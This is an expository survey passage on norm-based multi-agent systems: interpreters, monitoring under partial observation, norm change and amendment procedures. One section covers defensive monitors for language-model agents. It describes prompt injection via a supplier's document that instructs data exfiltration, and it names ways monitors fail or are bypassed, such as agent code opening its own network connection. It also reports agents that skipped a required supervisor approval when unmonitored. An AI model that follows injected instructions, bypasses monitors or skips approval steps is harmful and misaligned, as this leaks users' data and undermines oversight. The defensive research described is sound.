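Van Binsbergen and colleagues wrote eFLINT's reference interpreter to be readable rather than fast. They compared its speed with the Clingo version's on rules for which both give the same answers. In a test where each fact led to the next in a chain, the Clingo version was twice as fast on the shortest chain and 25 times as fast on the longest. Its speed advantage grew from 2 times to 17 times in a test that combined and compared many facts, and stayed at about 2 times in one with a lot of integer arithmetic.

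Clingo had a smaller advantage over the reference interpreter on long sequences of events with little to work out at each step, and that advantage fell from 94% at 64 steps to 82% at 1,024. The reference interpreter moves from one state to the next, as the one-flag algorithm does, whereas Clingo receives the rules and the whole history as a single problem. The reference interpreter beat Clingo only on a contrived task, listing the prime numbers up to a maximum, and even that result depended on how the rules were written.

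The rules of the Dutch data-sharing platform provide a more realistic test. The Clingo version took 0.4 seconds on the simplest scenario, in which nothing happens. On the most complex, with 49 statements, it took 3.7 seconds and the reference interpreter took 19.5 seconds. The reference interpreter took about 33 times as long as the Clingo version on one of the simpler scenarios, but about 5 times as long on the most complex.

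Clingo's missing features may matter more than its speed for a running system. The Clingo version needs all the rules and events before it starts, and it can't yet pause to request an unknown fact. The surrounding system has to store the history and resubmit it after new events. A delay of a few seconds is acceptable for approving a data transfer between organisations, but slow for a program that acts several times a minute.

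### Checking the tool calls of language-model agents

Language-model agents are programs of that kind. They affect the world through tool calls, which are structured requests such as `send_email` with a recipient and a text. A rule can refer to a tool call's name and arguments, whereas the model's reasoning is free text that a program can hardly check.

Recent policy languages mainly address the danger of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a supplier's document that the agent has to summarise may contain an instruction to send internal data to a stranger, and the agent may obey it. A norm in the agent's prompt offers limited protection, because the model may follow the attacker's text instead.

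Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE that works outside the model. Its norms are rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. FORGE permits negation only in stratified rules, so every query has exactly one answer and "ready if not ready" cannot occur. One rule covers the supplier's document:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

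FORGE must block an action `a` that sends something outside the organisation if untrusted material may have influenced it and it may carry secret data. Using an email tool, reading a supplier's document and reading a secret file are dangerous only in combination, so the monitor has to check what came before the email.

FORGE records this in an event graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an edge runs from each event to any later event that may depend on it. For example, a model's reply depends on every message in the history that the model received. Further rules pass the labels along the edges, so any event that depends on a tainted event is also tainted. Messages between agents are nodes too, so if one agent reads the supplier's document and asks a second agent to send the email, the taint passes to the second agent with the request.

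When an agent attempts a tool call, FORGE holds the call until the graph contains everything it may depend on. FORGE then gathers facts about the action, the identity and roles of whoever is behind it, and the relevant part of the graph, and evaluates the rules. A denial overrides any permission. If the rules produce neither, the operator's default applies. A blocked agent receives an explanation and can try something else.

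Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on several tasks:

| Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks of a secret file in 5 attacks | 5 | 0 |
| Unauthorised queries to a drug database in 15 trials | 40 | 0 |
| Airline customer-service tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer-service tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Successful attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark | 14.1% | 0.9% |
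| Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |

In the drug-database test, five specialised agents worked together to judge whether a drug was associated with a health outcome. An agent had to obtain a supervisor's approval before querying the database, and approval from an earlier session did not count. Without FORGE, the agents usually skipped this step. With FORGE, they were refused, asked for approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions, but the average time rose from 59 to 67 seconds with FORGE.

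In customer service, blocking a wrong action often helped the agent finish the job properly, but the effect varied by model. On airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

The last two rows of the table show that protecting an agent from attacks can also stop it from completing legitimate tasks. AgentDojo plants malicious instructions in the output of an agent's tools. Both columns include the benchmark's own defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool output. Adding FORGE prevented most of the remaining attacks, but the agent also completed far fewer legitimate tasks. Under a stricter policy, which bans all consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted material, 0.6% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks. The same monitor enforced both policies, so the difference in results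 comes from the norms. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may resist more of these attacks unaided.

With 32 agents running at once, the median time to reach a verdict was 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor. Most of the delay comes from agents that have to try again.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a simpler language, in which a rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, a bank transfer triggers a rule that checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family. If so, the system asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the action, replace it with another, or make the model re-examine its plan. In tests, AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions and added milliseconds of overhead. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for household robots. About 96% of what these rules flagged was hazardous,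 but they missed 29% of the hazards.

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a list of permitted tool calls for each task and updates it as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, compares each new list with the old one. If the new list only removes permissions, it takes effect at once. If it adds any, a person must approve it, unless the operator has set the system to approve or refuse all such requests automatically. An attacker who fools the model into proposing a new permission therefore still needs that approval. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo required approval. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded there from 39.9% to 1.0%, but this isn't directly comparable with FORGE's result because the starting points differ.

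Neither AgentSpec nor Progent traces how information passes from one agent to another. Progent can guard each agent in a group, but a rule about the supplier's document would be hard to enforce if one agent read the document and another sent the email. In FORGE, by contrast, someone has to settle the policy before the agent starts. A language model can translate a policy from English into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that it may omit or distort a condition, so someone has to check the result.

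All three systems mostly regiment norms, so they suit prohibitions better than duties. FORGE's rules also have no built-in notion of time, which makes deadlines awkward. A designer can work around this by making a duty a condition for something the agent wants to do. With a coding assistant, FORGE blocked uploads of new code until security scans had covered every recent edit. A conference could likewise hide the other reviews of paper 547 from Ines until she has uploaded her own.

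### What a monitor with a partial view can miss

In their train station example, Dastani and colleagues assumed that the interpreter observes every action. Real monitors often can't do this. In a survey of norm monitoring, Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith distinguish monitors that make errors from accurate ones that observe only part of what happens.

*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) studies the second kind. In its example, three robots move between offices, and a norm forbids them to enter an occupied one. Cameras cover only some corridors. Robot 1 starts in office A, robot 2 in D and robot 3 in E. A camera records robot 1 leaving A, while the other two enter A through corridors without cameras. Both break the norm, because A was occupied when they set off, but a monitor that relies on the cameras alone reports nothing. Then a camera records robot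 3 leaving A. Since robot 3 started in E, it must have entered A unobserved, and the monitor can report the violation one step late.

Criado and Such simulated this kind of reconstruction with up to 250 robots. With cameras in 40% of corridors, an ordinary monitor detected 31% of violations. Reconstruction raised this to 52%, although for 12 of those percentage points the monitor could tell only that a robot had broken the norm, not which move broke it. With cameras in 80% of corridors, the figures were 78% and 95%. The reconstruction used a fast approximate method because a full search for the missing actions takes exponential time. The robots moved at random, so a real monitor might do worse against agents that know where the cameras are and avoid them.

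Another option is to change the norm to suit the monitor. Alechina and colleagues imagine a road with a 60 mph limit and a speed camera that can only tell whether a car is going faster than 70. The monitor can report a violation for a car at 80, but has to return "undefined" for a car at 60 or 70. If the designer weakens the norm to a ban on speeds above 70, the camera can enforce it perfectly. Some drivers then go unpunished for driving at 70, but nobody is fined undeservedly. Alechina and colleagues show how to compute the weakened norm that misses the fewest violations, though this too can take exponential time. They also point out that agents need to know which norm is in force when they decide whether to comply. A designer who still hopes that people will drive at 60 may be reluctant to tell them that the ban only covers speeds above 70.

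FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. Agent code that opens its own network connection can bypass the monitor, and a function that starts several tasks at once may leave gaps in the event graph. In the AgentDojo tests, FORGE did not check the agent's final written answer, and some attacks succeeded through that answer alone.

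The effect of a missing record depends on how the rule is written. If a rule blocks an email when its sources are tainted, a missing link in the graph lets a leak through. If a rule blocks an email unless there is a record of approval, a missing record stops a legitimate message, and the agent or its user will probably notice. The second form is safer where a leak would do more harm than a delay.

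## What happens to existing duties when a norm changes?

A norm scheme has usually produced instances by the time someone changes it. If the chair rewrites `review_due` in the second week of reviewing, the new text determines what future reviewers will owe, but Ines and hundreds of other reviewers already have duties that the interpreter created from the old text. The software has to handle those duties somehow, even if only by leaving them unchanged.

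In *Programming Norm Change* (2010), Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer designed a language in which the programmer makes this decision explicitly. The programmer writes change rules, each of which takes effect at runtime when its condition on the facts holds. Some rules change only instances. For example, a rule could give three more days to any reviewer who reports an illness, without changing the scheme or anyone else's duties. Other rules change schemes, and the programmer chooses whether to leave existing instances alone (an instance-preserving change) or rewrite them to fit the new scheme (an instance-revising change).

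### A higher fee and a later deadline

Tinnemeier and colleagues describe one norm change that leaves existing duties as they were and one that alters them. When a conference raises its registration fee, only people who register afterwards owe the new fee, and anyone who has already registered still owes the old one. When the conference extends a deadline, the new deadline also applies to people who were already bound by the old one. Otherwise Ines would have to deliver her review by Friday, while a colleague who received the same paper a day after the announcement would have until Monday.

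A simple policy would revise existing instances when a change makes a norm easier to obey and preserve them when it makes the norm harder to obey. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) defines a change as relaxing a set of norms if the courses of events that violate the new set are only some of those that violated the old one, and as strengthening the set in the reverse case. Any other change is an alteration, such as a new rule about which of two cars has to wait at a narrow stretch of road. That change helps one driver and hurts the other, so the simple policy doesn't cover it.

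An earlier deadline relaxes a ban, such as the page limit, but makes a duty to deliver something, such as Ines's review, harder to obey. Dell'Anna and colleagues count it as a relaxation in both cases, because the norm then applies for less time.

Another of their examples shows how much the treatment of existing instances can matter. Autonomous cars use a 10 km road with a limit of 15 km/h, and the designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on it. A car that obeys the limit takes 40 minutes, so the designer could raise the limit to 20 km/h. Suppose one car is halfway along when the limit changes, after 20 minutes. If the change revises the car's instance of the norm, the car covers the second half in 15 minutes and just meets the target, whereas if the change preserves the instance, the second half takes another 20 minutes and the car misses the target.

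The law has a principle of non-retroactivity for changes that make a norm harder to obey. *Non-Retroactivity as a General Principle of Law* (Kryvoi and Matos, 2021) describes it as a prohibition on applying a law to events that took place before it was introduced. The principle is a binding norm of international law in criminal cases. It has become particularly controversial where states tighten climate regulation retroactively and investors challenge them before international tribunals. A conference that raised its fee and charged the increase to people who had already registered would face a similar objection, since they decided to come at the old price.

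### Changing the page limit while papers arrive

Tinnemeier and colleagues' longer example concerns a conference page limit. Their change rule applies once the conference has more than ten papers and over 25% of them exceed the limit. With 12 papers, four long ones are enough (33%), but three are not (exactly 25%). Without the condition on the number of papers, one long paper among the first three could change the norm for everybody.

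The change replaces one scheme with two. At the conference in this example, the chair might decide that references should no longer use up the allowance. The old scheme was

```
page_limit:  author(A,P) & submissions_open -> F(A, pages(P) > 15)      until submissions_close
```

and the two new ones could be

```
text_limit:  author(A,P) & submissions_open -> F(A, text_pages(P) > 15) until submissions_close
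total_limit: author(A,P) & submissions_open -> F(A, pages(P) > 18)      until submissions_close
```

Suppose that Noor, the author of paper 547, already has an instance of the old scheme, `F(noor, pages(547) > 15)`. An instance-preserving change would hold her to 15 pages in total, while an author who arrived an hour later could use 18. An instance-revising change replaces her instance with two:

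```
F(noor, text_pages(547) > 15) until submissions_close
F(noor, pages(547) > 18)      until submissions_close
```

The values A = noor and P = 547 carry over from the old instance, so the interpreter can fill in both new schemes. A new scheme with an extra variable, such as the name of a co-author, would need a value from another source.

If paper 547 has 14 pages of text and three of references, Noor now complies with both norms. But she exceeded the old limit when she uploaded the file, and the system recorded a violation as an institutional fact. The transition rule, which formally defines how a change moves the system from one state to the next, replaces norms but leaves institutional facts untouched. Noor therefore still has a violation on record for a norm that no longer exists. This is defensible, because she did break the limit that applied at the time. If the chair wants to forgive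 the authors whose papers prompted the change, somebody has to write another rule that removes the violations and refunds any fees.

The surviving records can also affect later changes. Right after the change, four of the 12 papers (33%) still have violations on record. The change rule cannot apply again because it replaces the `page_limit` scheme, which no longer exists. But a rule that raised the current limit by one page could apply again immediately, and repeatedly, until enough compliant papers had arrived to bring the share with violations down to 25%.

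The order of the change rules also matters, because one rule can create or remove the conditions for another. Suppose one rule moves Friday deadlines to Monday if the server fails, and another moves Monday deadlines to Wednesday because Monday is a public holiday. If the server rule applies first, Ines's Friday deadline moves to Monday and then to Wednesday. If the holiday rule applies first, it has no effect on her Friday deadline, which the server rule then moves to the holiday.

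Tinnemeier and colleagues leave it to the programmer to keep the norms consistent. A change rule could add a duty to publish reviewers' names while another norm forbids publishing them, and the interpreter would accept both. Testing each change rule separately would not reveal such conflicts.

### Undoing a change

Writing the opposite rule undoes a change that only replaced one number with another, but it doesn't undo every change. Tinnemeier and colleagues give a counterexample in which merging two schemes and then splitting them again leaves an agent with two obligations instead of the original one.

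Suppose one scheme obliges reviewers to deliver a review and another obliges discussion leaders to deliver a summary. Ines is only a reviewer, so her one obligation is to deliver a review.

| Step | Schemes | What Ines owes on paper 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `review_due`, `summary_due` | A review |
| Merge | `report_due` | A report |
| Split | `review_due`, `summary_due` | A review and a summary |

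After the split, the schemes are the same as they were at the start, but Ines now owes a summary that nobody asked her for. The merge turned both reviews and summaries into reports, and her instance of `report_due` doesn't record which it used to be. The interpreter therefore rewrites it as both a review and a summary, just as it rewrote Noor's one instance into two.

The system could save a copy of all the instances before each change and restore it later. That would give Ines her single duty back, but it would also delete duties that arose after the merge and bring back ones that agents had since fulfilled. It would be better to label each instance with the name of the scheme it came from. The split could then give Ines only a review, although the programmer would still have to decide how to treat instances created while the schemes were merged.

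### Repeal and annulment

If the conference drops its page limit altogether, it has to decide whether old violations still count. Legal systems have two ways to remove a norm. Repeal, or abrogation, ends the norm from now on and usually leaves its past effects in place. Annulment removes the norm and all its effects, including past ones. Governatori and Rotolo, in *Changing Legal Systems*, a two-part study from 2008, looked for a logic that could express both. In their terms, Tinnemeier and colleagues' treatment of Noor's violation resembles a repeal.

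A legal change may cancel only some of a norm's past effects. Governatori and Rotolo imagine a 2006 law that classes anyone with an annual income below 5,000 euros as needy, and another that lets needy people live in a council house for free. In 2007 the legislature retroactively repeals the definition, lowers the threshold to 3,000 euros and makes needy people eligible for medical aid. Jurists may argue that someone with an income of 4,000 euros who has had a council house since 2006 keeps the right to the house but no longer counts as needy, because otherwise they would also be eligible for medical aid. In other cases, all the past effects should survive, or only the indirect ones. A system that can only keep or erase all past effects therefore can't express every decision a legislature might make.

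### Treating norms as a set of statements

Governatori and Rotolo first tried to model norm change without representing time. The standard theory of how to revise a set of statements is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. An AGM belief set includes everything that follows from its members. Expansion adds a statement. Contraction removes a statement and enough others that the rest no longer imply it. Revision adds a statement after removing whatever contradicts it. One of AGM's postulates for these operations, recovery, requires that removing a statement and then adding it back restore everything that was there before. Ines's extra summary resembles a failure of recovery.

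Revising the set of conclusions can produce absurd results with legal rules. In one of Governatori and Rotolo's examples, people with a high income pay the top rate of tax, and Nino has a high income. The conclusions are that he has a high income and that he pays the top rate. If the system removes the statement about his income, it generates a new set of rules from what remains. The new set contains a single rule, which applies the top rate regardless of income, so correcting the evidence in one case has changed the law.

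The method also goes wrong when a conclusion has two independent reasons. Suppose a conference classes students as low earners and gives low earners a free place, while a separate rule gives students a free place directly. If the conference annuls the classification, students should keep their free places under the separate rule. But the method removes everything that follows from being a low earner, including the free place. Governatori and Rotolo conclude that satisfying all of AGM's postulates isn't enough, because a legal system has to keep track of which rule produced which effect.

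Base revision, which changes the rules themselves and then recomputes the conclusions, worked better. It used defeasible logic, in which a rule normally holds but an exception can override it. To annul a rule, the system deletes it. To repeal one, it also adds back, as separate statements, the conclusions that should survive.

Exceptions cause another departure from AGM, in which contraction can only remove statements. Suppose a paper appears in the proceedings unless someone has reported plagiarism. If the system stops accepting the report, it gains the conclusion that the paper appears. Similarly, a chair who deletes a seemingly minor rule may put an older rule back into effect.

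Retroactive changes were the hardest to handle. One method is to undo every change back to the relevant date, make the new change there, and redo the rest. Suppose that on Monday the conference has no late fee. On Tuesday the chair introduces one with effect from Monday, and on Wednesday the chair removes it, also with effect from Monday. To carry out Wednesday's decision, the system has to undo Tuesday's change and return to Monday's original rules, which have no late fee to remove. Wednesday's decision concerns Monday's rules as they stood after Tuesday's change, and a single sequence of versions cannot represent that.

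Governatori and Rotolo therefore judged base revision inadequate for retroactive change. Rotolo later softened this view in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory* (2010), which shows that base revision can, under some restrictions, capture significant aspects of both repeal and annulment.

### Two time lines

The second part of *Changing Legal Systems* solves this by giving each rule two dates, the date from which it is in force and the date of the version of the legal system that contains it. In the late fee example, Monday's version has no fee in force on Monday. Tuesday's version has a fee in force on Monday, and Wednesday's version does not. A retroactive change adds a new version with different rules in force for the same day and leaves the older versions unchanged.

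A question about the law therefore also requires two dates. The interpreter takes the version for one date, including any rules that persist from earlier versions, and then selects the rules in that version that are in force at the other date. Governatori and Rotolo illustrate this with an invented tax law. From 1 January, anyone whose taxable income for the previous year exceeds $100,000 on 31 January pays a top rate of 50%, computed at 28 February. On 15 February the legislature changes the rate to 30%. An employee passes the threshold with a salary payment on 4 January. Her rate is 50% if she files her return on 20 January, but 30% if she files after 15 February. Her income and the date of the computation are the same in both cases, so a system that stored only those could not determine which rate applies.

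With versions in place, repeal is simple. The new version contains the rule with its content cancelled from a given date, and conclusions that the system has already drawn can carry over from the old version. Annulment also has to find everything that depended on the rule. Governatori and Rotolo's example has four rules, which might look like this at a conference:

1. A paper with more than 15 pages is oversized.
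2. If a paper is oversized and its author has not paid the fee, the paper leaves the programme.
3. If a paper leaves the programme, there is a free slot.
4. If a speaker cancels, there is a free slot.

Suppose a 17-page paper has left the programme and a speaker has cancelled. If the chair repeals rule 1, all the conclusions stand and the paper stays out. If the chair annuls rule 1, the paper is no longer oversized, but rule 2 is still valid and its conclusion could carry over to the new version unless blocked. The system therefore marks "oversized" as annulled and uses a copy of each dependent rule to pass the mark to that rule's conclusion. It then blocks every conclusion still marked, which returns the paper to the programme. The free slot receives a mark through rule 3, but rule 4 gives an independent reason for the slot and cancels the mark. In this logic, repealing rule 1 takes one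 new rule and annulling it takes eight.

Neither operation can change what physically happened. If the organisers have already printed the programme, annulling the limit does not change the printed copies. The same problem arises with fines in Dastani and colleagues' train station example. The interpreter stores a passenger's fine as a brute fact, so annulling the ticket rule would remove the violation but leave the fine. For the annulment to help the passenger, a further norm must oblige somebody to pay the money back.

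### Changing the rules of an auction in eFLINT

eFLINT originally took a complete specification and then a scenario to check against it. Since its second version, in 2021, a user can enter declarations and events in any order, one at a time. van Binsbergen and colleagues made this change partly because the norms themselves may evolve while a system is running. A user can extend an existing type with new clauses or replace it with a later declaration of the same name.

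An extension can add conditions to a norm but not remove them. If David, the auctioneer, adds a condition to `place-bid`, such as having paid a deposit, bidders must satisfy it along with all the earlier conditions, so fewer bids are permitted. If he adds a violation condition to the payment duty, there are more ways to violate that duty. To remove a condition, he has to declare the type again.

Whether such a change affects existing duties depends on where eFLINT stores the information. Suppose Bob already owes 180 for the watch. The interpreter looks up the violation conditions in the duty's type whenever it checks his duty, so a new condition applies to him at once, as in an instance-revising change. The price is stored in the duty, so it stays at 180 even if David changes the increment, as in an instance-preserving change. eFLINT has no separate construct for choosing between the two,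 so the designer chooses, perhaps without noticing, when deciding what to store in the duty.

A change in the middle of the bidding can have odder effects. The price formula multiplies the increment by the number of earlier bids. With an increment of 20, Alice, Bob and Alice have bid 100, 120 and 140. David then lowers the increment to 10 to encourage more bids. When Chloe raises her hand, the formula gives 100 + 3 × 10 = 130. This is below Alice's 140, so the interpreter reports a violation but still records the bid. The next bidder gets a price of 140, which only equals Alice's bid, so this is also a violation. The bidder after that gets 150, which is permitted. The violations occur because the formula applies the new increment to the earlier bids too. David could have avoided them with a formula that adds the increment to the highest bid so far.

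Redefining a type can also leave old facts that do not fit the new definition. If a programmer redefines the single fact "valid marriage" so that it names the couple, the old fact does not show who is married. Van Binsbergen and colleagues list repairing such facts, which they call "data migrations", as a separate requirement from letting users modify a specification at runtime.

The Clingo version of eFLINT did not yet support live extension in 2026 because it needs all its input before it starts. Van Binsbergen and colleagues suggest that the surrounding system can store the specification, edit it, and call the interpreter again. This makes it easy to apply a new rule to past events by accident. If David adds the deposit rule at noon and resubmits the day's events, the interpreter also assesses the morning's bids under the new rule, and everyone who bid without a deposit is in violation.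 A designer can prevent this by making the rule depend on a fact, such as `deposit_required`, that becomes true only at noon in the list of events.

### Monitoring through a change

A monitor has to keep checking events while the norms change. Gómez-Sebastià, Álvarez Napagao and colleagues (2012), in *Towards runtime support for norm change from a monitoring perspective*, set out to add and remove norms in real time without stopping the monitor. They distinguish four operations. Suppose a 17-page paper arrived on Monday and is still on the server on Wednesday, when the chair either introduces a 15-page limit or removes an existing one:

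| Operation | What the chair does on Wednesday | Status of the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Prospective promulgation | Adds the limit from now on | In violation from Wednesday |
| Retroactive promulgation | Adds the limit with effect from Monday | In violation from Monday |
| Abrogation | Removes the limit from now on | Monday's violation stays on record |
| Annulment | Removes the limit and its past effects | No violation |

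The first row may look unfair, because the author uploaded the paper before there was any limit. The result follows from the norm's wording: `page_limit` forbids a state of affairs, and the long file is still there on Wednesday. A norm that banned the act of submitting a long paper would not affect this author.

Gómez-Sebastià and colleagues group Tinnemeier's work with earlier approaches that cover only changes that apply from now on, whereas Governatori and Rotolo also cover annulment. Gómez-Sebastià and colleagues add retroactive promulgation. An instance-revising change is hard to classify under this scheme because it alters duties that arose in the past but affects only what agents must do in future.

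The two retroactive operations are much more work for a monitor. A monitor that stores one flag per instance can discard each event once it has updated the flag. To add a limit backdated to Monday, it has to process every event since then, so those events must have been stored, and new ones arrive while it is catching up. To annul a norm, it has to find the violations that depended on the norm and any sanctions that followed from them. Gómez-Sebastià and colleagues add the states "in transition" and "deleted" to a norm's life cycle, alongside "in force". They give algorithms for the four operations, but leave to future work both testing their efficiency and ensuring that the norms remain consistent after a change.

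They also left open how their method would combine with changes to constitutive rules, which classify one thing as another. In Boella, Noriega and colleagues (2009), *09121 Abstracts Collection*, Aucher, Grossi and colleagues describe a logic of norm change that includes such rules. Changing them can have wide effects. In Gómez-Sebastià and colleagues' example, a raised hand counts as a bid at Sotheby's but as leaving at the Osaka fish market. If an auction house switched between these meanings at noon, the monitor would have to determine whether hands raised that morning still counted as bids, because the morning's payment duties depend on them.

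## Who may change the norms, and by what procedure?

In most of the examples so far, the conference chair changes a norm and everyone else has to accept it. Authors may object if the chair also submits papers. In an open system, where agents represent parties with competing interests, there may be nobody they all trust. The literature offers three other arrangements. The agents can decide, usually by a vote. The normative framework can change the norms by itself, based on what it observes. Or a designer can write fixed rules under which events or the agents' own actions can trigger changes.

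### Agents, the framework, or both

One reason to let agents change the norms is practical. Artikis and Pitt argue that conditions in open networks change too fast, too often and in ways too complex for a human operator to intervene. The members therefore need agreed rules and agreed procedures for changing them. *Internal vs. External* (2026) lets language-model agents change their society's rules. Each agent reads the society's constitution and the simulation results so far. It may then propose to add, modify or repeal rules, and must justify each proposal.

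Agents may also propose changes for their own benefit. Without restrictions, an author with a 17-page paper could raise the page limit to 17, submit the paper and set the limit back to 15. The limit would then constrain only authors who didn't change it. Norms are useful because they make agents act in ways they otherwise might not, so a system in which every agent can change every norm at will can't regulate its agents.

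A framework that changes the norms by itself doesn't need to submit a proposal, and it can observe all the members at once. Artikis (2010), in *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems*, describes such a design by Bou and colleagues for electronic institutions. Special "institutional agents" watch the members, learn which norms best serve the institution's goals in a given situation, and put those norms into force directly. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) uses an optimiser outside the society to search for whole constitutions that keep a simulated society stable. Each constitution is a set of prioritised rules in ordinary language.

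Somebody still has to choose the goals. If a conference set its framework to maximise the number of submissions, the framework might remove the page limit, which would give reviewers more to read. The reviewers would have no procedure for objecting and would struggle to predict the next change.

The change rules of Tinnemeier, Dastani and Meyer illustrate the third arrangement. In their conference example, the page limit changes without a vote once enough authors have submitted long papers. A programmer could also make the condition a successful vote or a server failure. Members can read such rules in advance and know which changes are possible. However, the system can make only the changes that the programmer thought of, and agents who know the condition can try to bring it about. With 12 papers, four authors could do so by agreeing to submit long ones and accept the violations.

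### Voting on the rules, and on the rules for voting

Artikis describes in detail a procedure that lets agents change the norms. The base protocol, level 0, governs a shared resource such as a processor. Agents called subjects ask a chair for "the floor", meaning temporary exclusive use of the resource. Members vote on changes to the rules of level 0 at level 1, and on changes to the rules of level 1 at level 2. A designer could add more levels, or replace the votes with negotiation.

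Most of the base protocol is fixed. Three parts are replaceable, and Artikis calls these degrees of freedom:

| Replaceable part | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Who is the best candidate for the floor | The earliest to ask, a random choice, someone with a particular use in mind, or someone without sanctions |
| How often in a row one subject may get the floor | 3, 6 or 9 times |
| What the holder may do with the resource | Anything, or only what the request stated |

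A complete specification takes one value from each row, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible specifications. Level 1 has one replaceable part, the majority required in a vote, and Level 2 has none.

A proposal goes through these steps:

1. A subject proposes a new specification for level 0 or level 1.
2. Another subject seconds it. Without a seconder, the proposal lapses.
3. If nobody objects, the change takes effect at once, without a vote.
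4. If somebody objects, the proposer and the objector argue the case. The members then vote, usually one level above the rules in question.
5. If the chair declares the motion carried, the new specification replaces the old one at the level below.

The chair of the resource also chairs the votes, but has no power to propose changes. Subjects with a sanction against them cannot vote. Even when the majority is clear, nothing changes unless the chair declares the result.

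Artikis restricts proposals through power and permission. A subject has the power to propose a specification only if it differs from the current one, no other vote at the same level is under way, and the specification passes a set of checks. One check excludes any specification that gives priority to a particular use but lets the holder of the floor do anything, since a subject could state one purpose to get the floor and pursue another. This check removes three of the 24 specifications. The designer knows all 24 in advance, so a program can check them before the system starts and avoid slow proofs at runtime.

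Permission depends on two further tests. One measures how far the proposed specification is from the current one, in order to favour gradual change. The designer gives each value a number and then applies a distance formula. Artikis used a weighted Manhattan distance in the trials, which adds up the differences between the parts:

d(s, s′) = Σ wᵢ |v(sᵢ) − v(s′ᵢ)|

Here s and s′ are the two specifications, v(sᵢ) is the number assigned to the value of part i, and wᵢ is that part's weight. Suppose "earliest to ask" is numbered 0 and "random" 1, with a weight of 2, while the limits of 3, 6 and 9 turns are numbered 0, 1 and 2, with a weight of 1. Changing to random choice then has a distance of 2, as does raising the limit from 3 turns to 9. If the greatest permitted distance is 3, a subject may propose either change but not both together. The members can still make both changes in two steps.

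The other test requires a proposed specification either to reach a minimum expected utility or to improve on the current one. Expected utility could be based on how long subjects wait for the floor. If the current specification falls below the minimum, every subject permitted to propose a better one is obliged to do so. The designer has to choose these thresholds carefully, because some values would leave no permitted move from most specifications. The thresholds can also change while the system runs.

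### How two subjects got round a queue

Artikis follows six subjects through a run of this protocol. At the start, the floor goes to whoever asked first, and both voting levels require a 75% majority. Subjects 1, 2, 3 and 5 ask for the floor in that order. Subjects 3 and 5 would prefer a random choice, which might give them the floor sooner. They first try to lower the majority they will need.

| Time | Event |
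|---|---|
| 14–17 | Subject 3 proposes a simple majority for level 1. Subject 1 objects and subject 5 seconds the proposal. |
| 28–31 | At level 2, five subjects vote for the change and one against (83%). The chair declares it carried. |
| 35–39 | Subject 5 proposes a random choice for level 0. Subject 3 seconds the proposal and subject 2 objects. |
| 51–54 | At level 1, three subjects vote for the change and two against (60%). The chair declares it carried. |
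| 58 | The chair gives the floor to subject 3. |

Subject 5 had the power to make the second proposal but not the permission, because a random choice had a lower expected utility than both the minimum and the existing rule. Having the power made the proposal valid, but subject 5 was sanctioned and lost its vote. Even with that vote, the proposal would have had only four out of six votes (67%) and would have failed under the original 75% rule. It passed because an earlier change had lowered the threshold to a simple majority. Subject 2 had voted for that change, and then lost second place in the queue.

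The two subjects broke one rule and, as a penalty, lost a vote they didn't need. A designer could prevent this by making the utility test a condition of power instead of permission, so that a harmful proposal would have no effect. But expected utility is an estimate, and a bad estimate would then block good changes completely. Artikis supplied the moves in this run, and a reasoning program worked out what each subject had the power, permission or obligation to do. The run shows that a computer can execute the procedure, but it doesn't measure how often real agents would exploit it.

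In this model, a successful motion takes effect everywhere at once. Artikis contrasts this with work by Serban and Minsky on systems in which many separate devices enforce the law. A change reaches those devices at different times, so for a "convergence period" some apply the old law while others apply the new one.

### Writing the power to amend as a norm

A rule that gives someone the power to change norms can itself be a constitutive norm. Boella and van der Torre (2004) include changes to the normative system among the things that constitutive norms regulate. At the conference, such a norm might state that a two-thirds vote of the programme committee counts as changing the page limit. A single member could not then change the limit by announcing a new one, just as a reviewer cannot accept a paper by sending an email with the word "accepted".

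Changing a definition can also change what people must do. In *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre imagine a society in which a fenced field counts as property and nobody may trespass on property. If the society adds that a field beside a river is not property, walkers may cross it, even though the ban on trespassing hasn't changed. Boella and van der Torre regard this as an advantage, since a society can adapt its definitions without rewriting every duty that refers to them. But it also lets whoever controls the definitions change the duties. If the committee needs a two-thirds vote to change the page limit, but the chair alone decides what counts as a page, the chair can in effect set the limit.

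*Source Norms and Self-Regulated Institutions* (Rubino and Sartor, 2007) defines source norms as norms that determine which other norms validly belong to a system. An institution with its own source norms is self-regulated because it can adopt new norms without outside help. One type, agreement-based source norms, lets a group change norms by deliberating. Artikis compares these to the rules of a meta-protocol but considers the formal version too restricted to support a running system.

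*When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?*, by King, Dignum and Jonker, gives a more detailed formal account by extending the norm language InstAL. Every rule has an identifier and a fact that records whether it is active. An amendment is an event that activates or deactivates a rule from a given time, which may be in the past. Further rules determine which acts count as amendments. If an act doesn't qualify, the rules stay as they were.

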